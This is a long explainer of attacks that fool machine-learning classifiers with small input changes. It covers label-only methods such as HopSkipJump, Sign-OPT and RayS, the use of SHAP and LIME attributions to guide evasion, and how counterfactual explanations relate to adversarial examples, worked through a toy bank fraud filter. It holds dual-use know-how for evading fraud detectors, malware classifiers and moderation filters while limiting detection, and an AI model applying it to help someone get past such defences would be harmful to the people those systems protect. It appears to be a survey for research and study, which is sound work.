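For L2 distance, Chen and colleagues stop the bisection once the remaining gap is d^(−3/2) times the initial one, where d is the number of features. That takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet photograph of 150,528 values. The probes take more queries, starting at 100 in the first round and increasing with the square root of the round number. The algorithm also subtracts the average answer from each φ, which reduces noise when x′ is slightly off the boundary and one answer dominates.

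In so many dimensions, 100 probes give only a poor estimate of the right direction. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive a formula for q random probes at right angles to one another. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction averages (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 100 probes and the 268,203 values of an image from their tests, the typical cosine is about 0.015, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Many attacks therefore draw their probes from a smaller space, such as smooth patterns stretched over the whole image. With 9,408 dimensions, the same 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.08. This helps only if smooth patterns can change the model's answer, since the attacker no longer tries any others.

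Even a rough estimate of which direction to move works better than random steps. On an ImageNet network, HopSkipJump, which uses such estimates, reached a median L2 distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack, which steps randomly, reached 36.86 and 2.71 with the same numbers of queries. A distance of 9.75 is equivalent to changing each colour value by about 6 of its 255 levels, and 0.84 to about half a level.

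### Searching over rays and arcs

Cheng and colleagues recast the problem in 2019 with an attack called OPT. Draw a ray from the original input x in some direction θ, and let g(θ) be the distance at which the ray first meets an input that fools the model:

g(θ) = the smallest r > 0 for which x + r·θ/‖θ‖ is misclassified.

The margin is the smallest value of g over all directions, so the attacker can search for it by gradually turning the ray to make g smaller. OPT estimates how g changes by comparing the values of g in slightly different directions, but computing each value takes a full bisection.

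Sign-OPT, a successor from 2020, checks only whether a turn helps, which takes one query. The attacker tests the point on the new ray at the old crossing distance. If that point fools the model, the new ray crosses the boundary sooner. For example, the ray that lowers only x1 crosses the thief's boundary at 1/3. If the thief turns it slightly, so that it also lowers x2 by a tenth as much as x1, the payment at distance 1/3 scores −0.13 and goes through, so the turn helps. The attacker tries about 200 random turns, adds up those that help, subtracts those that don't, and turns the ray in the resulting direction.

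RayS, also from 2020, uses L-infinity distance and considers only directions in which every feature moves up or down by the same amount. The fraud filter has four such directions. Lowering both features crosses the boundary at 1/7, raising x1 and lowering x2 crosses it at 1, and the other two never cross it. An image has too many such directions to try them all, so RayS reverses the direction's signs on large blocks of pixels, keeps a reversal if it brings the crossing closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of the bisections by testing two candidate directions at the same distance. If only one fools the model, its crossing is closer, and the attacker doesn't need to locate either crossing exactly.

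The fast gradient sign method also uses one plus or minus sign per feature, which a white-box attacker can compute at once from the gradient. RayS in effect recovers these signs more slowly. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under assumptions about the loss, the direction RayS finds aligns with the signs up to an error that depends on how well RayS chooses its blocks.

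Some attacks assume that the boundary is nearly flat around the current crossing. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this fails where the boundary bends sharply. The attack CGBA (2023) searches along a semicircle instead. One end is the current crossing, at distance D from the original, and the other end is the original itself. Points on the semicircle have the form

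x + D·cos φ·(cos φ·u + sin φ·v),

where u points from the original to the current crossing, v is a direction at right angles to u, and φ runs from 0 to 90 degrees. CGBA uses HopSkipJump-style probes to choose v so that the path first enters the adversarial region. Since the path ends at the original, which the model classifies correctly, it must cross the boundary again, whatever the boundary's shape. The new crossing is closer, because the distance from the original is D·cos φ.

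On a flat boundary, searching along a semicircle in the correct plane finds the nearest crossing in a single pass. The thief's crossing at (1.667, 1) gives D = 1/3, with u pointing towards lower x1 and v towards lower x2. The semicircle meets the boundary where cos φ = 0.6, at the payment (1.88, 0.84), which is 0.2 away. This is the minimum distance because an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. With thousands of features, the attacker can only estimate the correct plane and must repeat the search.

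### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 achieve

Recent attacks have improved mostly through better starting points and prior knowledge. DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, chooses its first direction by measuring how strongly the image varies at each spatial frequency. It puts more of the perturbation where the variation is greater, since networks tend to be more sensitive there. This takes no queries, and the first direction crosses the boundary at an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for random noise. Later steps reverse blocks of signs, as RayS does, but the blocks follow the pattern of the first direction instead of cutting across it.

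In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) address targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong class. Even finding a direction that reaches that class is hard. On ImageNet, a direction built from a random image of another class reached the target class 0.5% of the time, and one built from an image of the target class reached it 10.1% of the time. GuidedRay makes many altered copies of one target-class image, uses a single query to test the direction each copy gives, and starts RayS's search from the first direction that reaches the target class.

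Xu and colleagues extend Sign-OPT with two attacks. ARS-OPT adds momentum, so each change in the ray's direction takes account of earlier ones. PARS-OPT also uses gradients from surrogate models as extra probe directions. In the table of main results, percentages are success rates within a fixed L-infinity limit, where 1 is the full range of a colour value. The other figures are mean L2 distances, so lower is better.

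| Attack and source | Target | Queries | Limit | Result | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, Liu and colleagues | ImageNet, any wrong class | 50 | 0.05 | 55.0% | 22.5% (ADBA) |
| DPAttack | ImageNet, any wrong class | 1,000 | 0.05 | 97.5% | 93.5% (ADBA) |
| GuidedRay, Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, chosen class | 5,000 | 0.03 | 81.0% | 69.5% (Bounce) |
| GuidedRay | ImageNet, chosen class | 5,000 | 0.2 | 40.2% | 35.5% (HopSkipJump) |
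| PARS-OPT, two surrogates, Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, any wrong class | 2,000 | none | 9.91 | 13.42 (Prior-OPT) |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | ImageNet, any wrong class | 10,000 | none | 3.05 | 3.12 (Prior-OPT) |
| ARS-OPT, smaller probe space | ImageNet, chosen class | 20,000 | none | 3.79 | 8.91 (QEBA) |

The advantage of DPAttack and PARS-OPT is largest at small query budgets. At 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeds on 8 more of the 200 test images than ADBA, and by 5,000 both succeed on every image. A targeted attack remains much harder, even with larger changes to the image. GuidedRay's ImageNet limit of 0.2 lets each colour value move by up to 51 of 255 levels, which people can easily see. GuidedRay's success rate rises from 40.2% to 77.4% when it has 30 images of the chosen class instead of one.

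Momentum explains only part of the results of Xu and colleagues. Plain ARS-OPT did slightly worse than the older Sign-OPT on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries, with a mean distance of 9.30 against 8.79, but better on a Swin Transformer, with 7.21 against 9.90. Drawing the probes from the smaller space of 9,408 dimensions had a larger effect, reducing the distance to about 4 on both networks.

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. Within a limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on every image sent to Google Cloud Vision, using 19 queries on average, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. On Tencent's service, DPAttack succeeded on 75% of images and ADBA on 33%. A few dozen queries can therefore be enough to fool a deployed system when the attacker will accept any wrong label.

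Khine and colleagues adapt CGBA to search the compressed representation of an image inside an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. They report perturbations one-sixth the size of those from earlier methods in targeted attacks on the network ResNet-50. They mainly want the perturbations to look natural, which the distances in the table don't measure.

### What a query costs

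Rate limits slow these attacks only slightly. Chen and colleagues report that in 2019 Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 100,000 queries would take under an hour, and a long HopSkipJump run of 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes. Fees are a bigger obstacle for an attacker who has many images to alter, and a provider may notice a long series of nearly identical queries.

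Some answers also cost far more than others. Each time the bank flags a test payment, it may block the card, while a payment that goes through costs the thief little. Salmani and colleagues describe the same imbalance for someone trying to get banned pictures past a social network's filter. On X, a user could make up to 2,400 posts a day, but about 5 to 10 violations would lead to suspension. Ordinary label-only attacks trigger the filter with about half of their queries, so an attacker allowed 10 violations would lose the account after about 20 posts. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker should minimise

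total cost = c·(flagged queries) + (unflagged queries).

For their earlier "stealthy" attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues counted only the flagged queries. Their version of HopSkipJump could make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, those 100 violations would use up 10 accounts, but the million unflagged posts would exceed the daily limits of about 400 accounts.

Salmani and colleagues adapt both parts of the search to the cost ratio, c. First, they replace the midpoint with a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end to the flagged end. With c = 1, this is ordinary bisection. With c = 9, the thief would first try (1.1, 1) instead of (1.5, 1), and would probably need more queries but draw fewer flags. At c = 1,000, ordinary bisection costs about 2.5 times as much as the uneven version. Second, they move the centre of the random probes away from the boundary,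 into the unflagged region. This makes flagged answers rarer, and the estimate gives each one more weight.

They tested the uneven bisection on four attacks against two ImageNet classifiers, and the shifted probes on the three attacks that use probes. When flagged queries cost twice as much as the rest, the gains were mostly small. When flagged queries cost 1,000 times as much and the total cost was 250,000, the changes roughly halved HopSkipJump's median distance, from 23.72 to 12.28 on one classifier and from 22.46 to 10.74 on the other. CGBA's median distance fell by about 40%, to around 6. The probe method assumes that the boundary is roughly flat nearby, and it adds a setting that an attacker may have to tune.

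### When the input must be a valid record

All these attacks move freely through a continuous space, which suits images. A bank's records contain categories, whole numbers and fields that depend on one another. A payment either goes to a merchant or doesn't, for example, so an attacker can't set that field to 0.84. The attacker needs the smallest δ that changes the model's output while keeping x + δ a record that could exist.

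Suppose x1 comes in steps of 0.1 and x2, which depends on the type of merchant, can only be 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The nearest boundary point, (1.88, 0.84), no longer corresponds to any payment. Rounding it to the nearest valid payment gives (1.9, 1), which scores 0.7, so the filter flags it. The nearest valid payment that gets through is (1.6, 1), which is 0.4 away, twice the margin, and in a different direction from the one DeepFool computes.

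Categories cause trouble for most of the methods. Models often store a category as a row of zeros with a single one, such as (0, 1, 0) for the second of three merchant types. A gradient step turns this into meaningless fractions, and bisection fails because the midpoint between two merchant types isn't a merchant type. HopSkipJump's probes are too small to change a category or a whole number. The Boundary Attack adapts more easily because it accepts any yes-or-no test of success. The attacker can add validity to the test and discard impossible records without querying the model, but must also propose jumps large enough to reach another valid record.

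When fields are linked, changing one can change others. A thief who splits one large payment into two lowers x1 from 2 to 1, which lowers the score from 1 to −2 under the original formula. But suppose the bank also counts recent payments and adds 2.5 to the score for each extra one within the hour. If the bank applies that addition to both halves, each scores 0.5 and the filter flags both. The attacker therefore has to search over actions, such as splitting a payment or choosing another merchant, and recompute every field that each action affects.

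Banks often use decision trees for tabular data. A tree's score stays constant until a feature passes a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This leaves the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool with no direction to follow, even when the attacker has full access to the model. A thief who knows the thresholds can instead list the changes that would move a feature past one and try the easiest first. If the thief can alter only a few fields, the list may be short enough to check completely, which would be infeasible for the 150,528 values of a photograph.

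## How do feature attributions help an attacker change a prediction?

A feature attribution gives an attacker a ranked list of features, which is most useful when there are too many to try one by one. The attacker can change only the features with the largest attribution scores. The sign of each score may also indicate whether to increase or decrease the feature's value.

An attribution saves an attacker work only if it picks out features that strongly affect the score. By the formula of Xu and colleagues, 100 random probes across all 150,528 values of a photograph give a direction whose cosine with the gradient is typically about 0.02. Probing only 1,000 of the values raises the cosine within that smaller space to about 0.25. But if those values are chosen at random, they contain only about 8% of the gradient's length, so the overall cosine is still about 0.02 (0.25 × 0.08). If they instead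 held half of the gradient's squared length, the overall cosine would be about 0.18.

### A list made from derivatives

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, made such a list for an attacker with white-box access. Their method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, adapts the saliency map, a picture that researchers had used to show which pixels matter to a network. It computes how fast the output Fj for each class j changes with each feature xi. To push an image towards a chosen class t by brightening pixels, it gives each pixel the score

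S(i) = (∂Ft/∂xi) × |Σ ∂Fj/∂xi|,

where the sum covers every class except t. The score is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the output for t or raise the total for the other classes. The attacker changes the highest-scoring pixel, recomputes the map and repeats until the network gives the answer t or the number of changed pixels reaches a cap.

Few single pixels have both a positive derivative for the target class and a negative total derivative for the other classes, so Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and a total of 0.1 for the others, and the corresponding values for a second pixel are −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with sums of 4.5 and −5.9. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the attack reached the chosen class in 97.10% of attempts and changed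 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. It changed those pixels by a large amount, unlike the fast gradient sign method, which makes a small change to every pixel.

For the fraud filter, the corresponding map for lowering features scores x1 and x2 in the ratio 9 to 16. The thief would lower x2, which does need a smaller change than x1 to alter the prediction. The map identifies the right feature because it uses derivatives, which measure sensitivity, the change in the output for a small change in a feature. However, computing derivatives exactly requires the model's parameters, and the attributions a service might show its users often measure something else.

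### Contribution is not sensitivity

The feature with the largest SHAP value is not always the one an attacker can change least to flip the prediction. If both features of the fraud filter average zero, the SHAP values for the payment at (2, 1) are 3 × 2 = 6 for x1 and 4 × 1 = 4 for x2, but flipping the prediction still takes a smaller reduction in x2 than in x1.

In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is

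φi = wi × (xi − average of xi).

This SHAP value is the feature's contribution. It combines the weight wi, which the attacker wants, with the feature's distance from its average, so a feature with a large weight can have a value of zero. For example, a payment at (3.2, 0) scores 0.6. Its x2 is average, so SHAP gives x2 a value of zero and x1 a value of 9.6. But lowering x2 by 0.15 is enough to cross the boundary, while x1 would have to fall by 0.2. A thief who relied on the SHAP ranking would rule out the better feature to change.

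The sign of a contribution can also be misleading. If x1 were −1, its contribution would be −3, but raising it would still raise the score. To lower the score, the thief should move features with positive contributions towards their averages and features with negative contributions further away. A thief who knows the averages can also divide each SHAP value by the feature's difference from its average, which gives 6/2 = 3 and 4/1 = 4, the filter's weights. For a curved model, this gives at best a kind of average slope between a typical input and the current one, which may be quite different from the slope near the boundary.

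Contribution is the right measure when the attacker has to replace a feature outright, such as by deleting a word from a message or switching a yes-or-no feature. If the thief could only swap a feature for its average value, changing x1 would lower the score by 6 and changing x2 would lower it by 4. LIME's weights approximate slopes when it adds small random noise to the input, and the effect of removing a feature when it deletes words or greys out image patches.

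### Leaving out the changes that do not help

Malware detectors often use yes-or-no features, such as whether a program calls a particular system function. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) ran the same attack with and without explanations. One of their datasets describes 40,000 Windows programs by 1,549 of these features. The attack could add features to a malicious program but not remove any, and it kept adding them until the classifier labelled the program benign. They then used LIME and SHAP to examine the changes and found that, across all the datasets, an average of 36% had pushed the prediction back towards the original class.

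In the guided version, the attack changed only features that LIME or SHAP had marked as supporting the correct class in the original input. This lowered accuracy under attack by a further 13.4 percentage points on average across eight models. Accuracy fell to zero for four of the five models trained on program behaviour, from between 6% and 22%. On a second malware dataset, which describes the files themselves, a tree-based model's accuracy fell from 56.06% to 27.16%, but a neural network's fell only from 12.08% to 11.7%. A digit classifier's accuracy fell from 33.1% to 24.67%.

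Amich and Eshete think the yes-or-no features probably explain the near-total success on program behaviour, since flipping such a feature once changes it as much as possible. Their comparison does not give the number or size of the changes, so the guided attack may have altered the programs more or less than the unguided one. The share of unhelpful changes also fell from 36% to about 16%, but they used the same tools to choose the features and judge the results, so part of that improvement is automatic.

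Amich and Eshete (2021) built *EG-Booster*, a general-purpose addition to existing attacks. It starts from an altered image produced by another attack. It first restores the original value of every feature with a negative attribution, meaning one that already counted against the correct class, unless doing so makes the model classify the image correctly again. If the model still gives the correct answer, *EG-Booster* adds random changes to features with positive attributions and shrinks any change that breaks the perturbation limit. It uses only the signs of the attributions because their sizes vary more between runs of LIME or SHAP.

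When combined with seven attacks, including projected gradient descent and HopSkipJump, the booster raised the evasion rate by an average of 28.78% on a digit classifier, 6.23% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5.41% on an adversarially trained one. The limits on the perturbation stayed the same, which makes this a better-controlled test than most. However, the booster cannot do worse than the original attack, because it keeps every success and checks the model's prediction again after each change. Some of the gain may come from this extra searching rather than from the attributions. Running the same second stage on randomly chosen features would separate the two effects.

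### Ranking the fields of a record

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a label-only attack for records that mix numbers with categories. The attack uses SHAP values at every stage.

The attack first expands outwards from the original record. At each try, it picks one feature with probability proportional to its absolute SHAP value. It changes a number by a random amount or swaps a category for another valid one, allowing larger changes until the model's label switches. It then bisects between the last record with the old label and the first with a new one to get close to the boundary. Finally, it refines the result by taking the feature that has moved furthest on a SHAP-based scale and moving it one step back towards its original value. It keeps the step if the model is still wrong, then tries again. Throughout, it corrects any proposed change that breaks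 the rules for a valid record.

Kazoom and colleagues tested the attack against eight classifiers on five datasets, with at most ten iterations for each record. Success rates ranged from 95.37% to 100%. On a dataset of credit card applications, the attack succeeded 97.43% of the time against logistic regression and 95.73% of the time against a decision tree. An earlier black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha had success rates of 59.54% and 32.37% against models of the same types.

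These figures do not show that SHAP made the difference. The two studies trained their own models and set no common limit on the changes, and Kazoom and colleagues report neither the size of their perturbations nor a run that picks features at random. Without a limit, an attacker can always turn a refused applicant into one who deserves the card. This problem is clearest in two datasets where the attack succeeded against every model 100% of the time. In one, the model predicts which way a balance tips, given the weights and their distances from the centre. In the other, it predicts whether a player has won at noughts and crosses. Changing a weight or a square can change the true answer, and the model should then change its label.

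The method also treats contribution as sensitivity. According to the paper's appendix, changing the feature with the largest SHAP value changes the output most, but this is false for the fraud filter. The procedure there then moves that feature in the direction of its SHAP value's sign. With the paper's step of 0.1, the thief's x1 would rise from 2 to 2.1 and the score from 1 to 1.3, away from the boundary. The search described in the main text avoids this problem because it tries random changes in both directions and checks the label.

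Refinement relies on a distance that multiplies each squared change by the feature's SHAP value:

d² = Σ |φj| × (xj − x′j)².

For the thief, this distance is 6 times the squared change in x1 plus 4 times the squared change in x2. The shortest crossing by this distance lowers x1 by about 0.09 and x2 by about 0.18. So the attack proposes changes to x1 60% of the time, even though the shortest crossing changes x2 more. For the payment at (3.2, 0), changing x2 would add nothing to the distance, but the attack would never propose it.

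### Which way to move a pixel

In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) use SHAP values to choose which pixels to change, in which direction and by how much. They plotted pixels' SHAP values against brightness and found a butterfly-shaped pattern. Very dark and very bright pixels could have large values of either sign, while pixels at about 0.4 of full brightness had values near zero. One would expect this from the linear formula, since a pixel close to its average brightness contributes little, whatever its weight.

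The attack moves pixels that support the correct class towards the neutral middle, and pixels that oppose it towards black or white. Mollard and colleagues consider the second half essential. Neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information, so if the attacker only removes the supporting evidence, the same shape remains visible as a gap. The attack leaves most pixels alone. It changes those whose SHAP values are large, with two standard deviations as a suggested threshold, and whose brightness is near either end of the range. Each change is proportional to the SHAP value. (The published formula subtracts the absolute value from bright pixels and adds it to dark ones, which would move both kinds towards the middle. The rule described in words needs the sign as well.)

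The table compares the attack with a version of the fast gradient sign method by the share of images each caused the classifier to misclassify.

| Images | Gradient method | Its limit ε | SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52% | 0.2 | 73% |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 0.01 | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 34% | 0.2 | 60% |
| Human faces | 69% | 0.2 | 98% |

Mollard and colleagues matched the two attacks by eye, choosing strengths at which the changes looked about equally faint. The SHAP attack's strength setting, which ran from 1.5 to 80, multiplies a different quantity from the other attack's, so the settings can't be used to compare the sizes of the changes. One attack may have made larger changes than the other.

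The gradient method's results are also surprisingly weak. A limit of 0.2 allows changes of 51 out of 255 levels, yet 8 levels were enough to fool the CIFAR-10 network of Crawford and colleagues on almost every image. Mollard and colleagues attribute the weak results to gradient masking, in which the gradient of the loss becomes too small or erratic to guide an attack. This is plausible for a very confident classifier, whose loss is almost flat. But an attacker with white-box access can often get around a flat loss by following the gradient of the raw score, as DeepFool does. A comparison with such an attack would show whether SHAP helps an attacker who already has the parameters. On cats and dogs, where the gradient method worked normally, it outperformed the SHAP attack with a limit of only 0.01.

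### Borrowing pixels from another class

Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSUB*, take the replacement values from real images. Their attack, XSub, first collects some images of another class and gets an explanation for each. It keeps the image containing the single pixel with the highest attribution for that class, which Vu and colleagues call the golden sample. The attacker then swaps the K most important pixels of the original image for the K most important pixels of the golden sample:

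x′ = x − α·(top K pixels of x) + β·(top K pixels of the golden sample).

With α = β = 1, this is a plain substitution, and larger values amplify it. The attacker can prepare golden samples in advance, so each new image needs only a small, fixed number of queries, while label-only searches can need thousands.

On CIFAR-10, changing one pixel succeeded 10.30% of the time without amplification and 79.62% of the time when the amplification reached 100. However, a pixel amplified 100-fold will generally lie far outside the range that an image file can store, so an attacker who had to upload a file would have to reduce it. Changing 90 pixels with mild amplification (α = 1, β = 3) succeeded 96.01% of the time, but people could see the changes once about 30 pixels were changed.

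Vu and colleagues do not test the swap on randomly chosen pixels. They compare it only with EG-Booster, for which they quote a success rate of 28.87%. They appear to have misread that figure, since Amich and Eshete give nearly the same number, 28.78%, as the average increase that their method added to other attacks on digits. Vu and colleagues also say that they attacked only the 9,806 images the classifier had got right, but an accuracy of 82% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would leave about 8,200.

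### Where the attacker gets the attribution

XSub assumes that the service returns an explanation with every prediction. The attack needs a number for each pixel, far more detail than a customer would normally get when asking why a payment failed. In the experiments, the numbers came from DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP that works through the layers of a neural network. An outsider could not run DeepExplainer on a hidden model, so the provider would have to run it and return the full result.

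*EG-Booster* is meant for developers testing their own models before release, with the attack and the explanation tool on the same machine, so getting explanations is not a problem. Kazoom and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only labels, but do not say how that attacker obtains SHAP values. The attacker could train a surrogate model and explain that, though the feature ranking would be only as good as the surrogate. Alternatively, the attacker could run Kernel SHAP on the labels themselves, counting "flagged" as 1 and "not flagged" as 0.

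With the fraud filter, the second way doesn't rank the features. The thief has to test four payments if the background value is zero for both features: (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The filter flags only the first. Each feature therefore changes the prediction in one of the two orders in which the features can be added, so both get a SHAP value of 0.5. Averaging over many background payments might break the tie, but it would take more queries, and the result would still measure contribution.

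A bank that names only its main reason for refusing a payment reveals less, but a thief can still use that reason. If it comes from SHAP, the bank would cite the size of the payment (x1), and the thief would lower it even though changing x2 would be easier. The hint is imperfect, but the thief gets it without extra work, and a thief who cannot choose another merchant loses nothing by following it.

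### The same limits, with and without an explanation

The most careful comparison uses object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they recognise in a picture. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran three existing attacks that use the detector's confidence scores. They ran each attack twice under identical limits, once on the whole image and once on only the pixels that an explanation had singled out. Their explanation is a minimal sufficient set, a smallest group of pixels that still produces the detection when everything else is masked. A tool called ReX covers parts of the image, ranks the pixels by their responsibility for the result, and builds the set from that ranking.

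The table gives each attack's success rate on the YOLO detector, first without the explanation and then with it. The first two attacks could change the image by at most 4/255 in normalised L2 distance, and the third could change at most 0.5% of the pixels.

| Attack | Make the detection vanish | Change its label | Add a false detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7% → 24.0% | 5.4% → 1.3% | 79.2% → 70.4% |
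| Parallel Rectangle Flip | 17.7% → 11.2% | 0.2% → 0.3% | 55.6% → 56.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9% → 64.1% | 5.6% → 3.2% | 88.2% → 73.7% |

The explanation lowered the success rate in seven of the nine cases and raised it by less than one point in the other two, but it made the changes harder to see. Square Attack normally alters about 99% of an image, and with the explanation it altered 7% or less. Sparse-RS changed the same number of pixels with or without the explanation, but when it made detections vanish, the explanation reduced a standard measure of visible difference from 0.241 to 0.065. An attacker would therefore benefit from the explanation only if hiding the change mattered more than causing a wrong prediction.

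An attacker who has to compute the explanation generally uses more queries than the explanation saves. Guided by the explanation, Square Attack needed an average of 23 queries to add a false detection instead of 107, but finding the pixel set took about 2,125 calls to the model for each image. Even if the attacker reuses the set for all three goals, the average savings for Square Attack total fewer than 1,100 queries. The attacker would save queries overall if the service supplied the explanation without requiring extra calls.

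Navaratnarajah and colleagues also tested attackers who see only the detector's boxes and labels, where the baseline attack is much weaker. At an equal level of visible change, noise placed along the edge of the box made 9.96% of detections vanish, while noise centred on the most important pixels, as ranked by the tool D-RISE, removed 32.67%. The guided method also tried many patterns and strengths and refined the best, so the explanation alone does not account for the threefold gain. The result still suggests that guidance helps most when the attacker has little other information.

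Explanations also revealed places to attack that a person would not think of. In 62.45% of cases, some of the pixels sufficient for a detection lay outside the box the detector drew around the object. Navaratnarajah and colleagues made YOLO stop detecting a cake by blurring a few pixels outside the cake's box, although the box covered most of the picture. Attacks outside the box succeeded less often than attacks inside it (3.3% against 7.8% for simple one-step alterations), but the successful ones changed less than a third of the area.

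## Are counterfactual explanations adversarial examples?

A counterfactual explanation gives an attacker a specific change that crosses the decision boundary, whereas a feature attribution only suggests where to look for one. For the flagged payment at (2, 1), the explanation might be that the payment would have gone through with x2 at 0.75. A thief who can choose a merchant with that x2 value can evade detection just by following the explanation.

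An untargeted attack looks for the input x′ closest to x, as measured by a distance d(x, x′), for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). A counterfactual method looks for the closest x′ for which f(x′) is the class the person wants. With two classes these are the same problem, and with more than two the counterfactual problem is the same as a targeted attack. Both fields often replace the condition on f(x′) with a penalty, as in the counterfactual search described earlier. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Researchers disagree about whether the two differ in more than name.

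### Features that people understand

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that generating counterfactual explanations and generating adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They ask why the same computation gives a bank customer useful advice but an image researcher a baffling error.

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples fail as explanations. First, attacks use the wrong distance measure, which spreads tiny changes over many pixels, whereas an explanation should change only a few features. Browne and Swift reply that Su and colleagues fooled networks by changing a single pixel, and the result still explained nothing. Second, altered images are not "possible worlds" because nothing like them would occur naturally. But attackers have printed such images, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled the classifier.

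Browne and Swift attribute the difference to the meaning of the features. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured a loan understands the reason for the refusal. If the explanation had named race instead, the applicant would have grounds to contest the decision. The redness of one pixel does not give a person a comparable reason why a network labelled a photograph "building". If units inside the network matched human concepts, a counterfactual could use those units instead of pixels. For example, it could be that more activity in a hubcap unit would have changed the label to "car". Researchers have found some units with a clear meaning, but others respond to cats, foxes and cars.

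This explains well why the same computation is informative in a bank and opaque in a vision laboratory, but it is less help in deciding whether an input is an attack. Both features of the fraud filter have plain meanings, and a thief can understand "choose a less unusual merchant" as easily as an honest customer can. Changes to pixels can also be informative. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) builds attacks on image classifiers through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The model filters out the noise-like part of the perturbation, which turns the attack into an explanation. The meaning seems to lie in the pattern of the change, and even a change to pixels can have a meaningful pattern.

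### The true class and the nearest point

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ by definition, even when the same search produces them. A counterfactual is an input as close as possible to the original input x that the model places in another class. An adversarial example is any input within a chosen distance ε of x that the model wrongly places in another class.

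The main argument starts from a hypothetical perfect classifier of handwritten digits. Given an image of a 3, the search still returns a counterfactual, perhaps a 9 drawn to look as much like that 3 as possible. The classifier correctly labels it a 9, so there is no misclassification. This model therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same objects. Browne and Swift could accept this, because they equate the procedures, not the outputs that Freiesleben distinguishes. An attack on the perfect classifier would return the same 9.

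Freiesleben also explains why the search mostly returns misclassified inputs when applied to images. Image classes lie far apart, so the closest input with another label is likely to be unlike the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler dependencies, and counterfactual methods for it usually change few features and add constraints that keep the result realistic.

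The second, lesser difference is that closeness matters more for an explanation than for an attack. Suppose the fraud filter also recorded the currency of each payment but ignored it. A payment with x2 at 0.75 and a different currency would get through, so it would work as an attack, but it would mislead as an explanation because it suggests that the currency mattered. Requiring the nearest crossing rules out such irrelevant changes. Applied strictly, the requirement also rules out the crossing that DeepFool found on the curved boundary, because another was slightly nearer. That seems too strict for advice to a customer, and Freiesleben allows that a slightly more distant input can still be a relevant explanation.

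An input may have several nearest points across the decision boundary. If the fraud filter gave x1 and x2 equal weights, the thief could split the same total reduction between them in any proportion under L1 distance. An attacker needs only one of these points. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, express the full explanation as a list of alternatives that covers every nearest point. They also define a narrower kind of explanation, a set of conditions on features that guarantees the changed prediction for more than one input. This guarantee would also help an attacker, who could choose the most convenient record that meets the conditions.

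Neither of Freiesleben's criteria has become standard. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds no single definition of a counterfactual and derives different types from different sets of requirements. One possible requirement is that everyone with the same decision receives the same explanation, which rules out giving each person their own nearest crossing of the decision boundary. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses the older definition of an adversarial example as an imperceptible, non-random perturbation, without requiring misclassification. It reuses counterfactuals with sufficiently small changes as adversarial examples during training. This is reasonable if small changes don't alter the true class, which is usually the case in photographs, but changing one field in a bank's records can alter it.

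The true class distinguishes an attack from advice better than meaning does, but Freiesleben assigns it to the input's values, and two payments with identical values can have different true classes. If a thief and an honest customer each make a payment at (2, 0.75) and the filter passes both, it misclassifies only the thief's.

### When two methods return the same point

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared particular algorithms instead of definitions. One of their results concerns DeepFool and the method of Wachter and colleagues. It assumes a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and squared L2 distance. The counterfactual method then minimises

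(f(x′) − s)² + λ·‖x′ − x‖²,

where s is the score it aims for. Here λ multiplies the distance, so a small λ gives priority to changing the prediction. The best perturbation is

δ = (s − f(x))·w / (λ + ‖w‖²).

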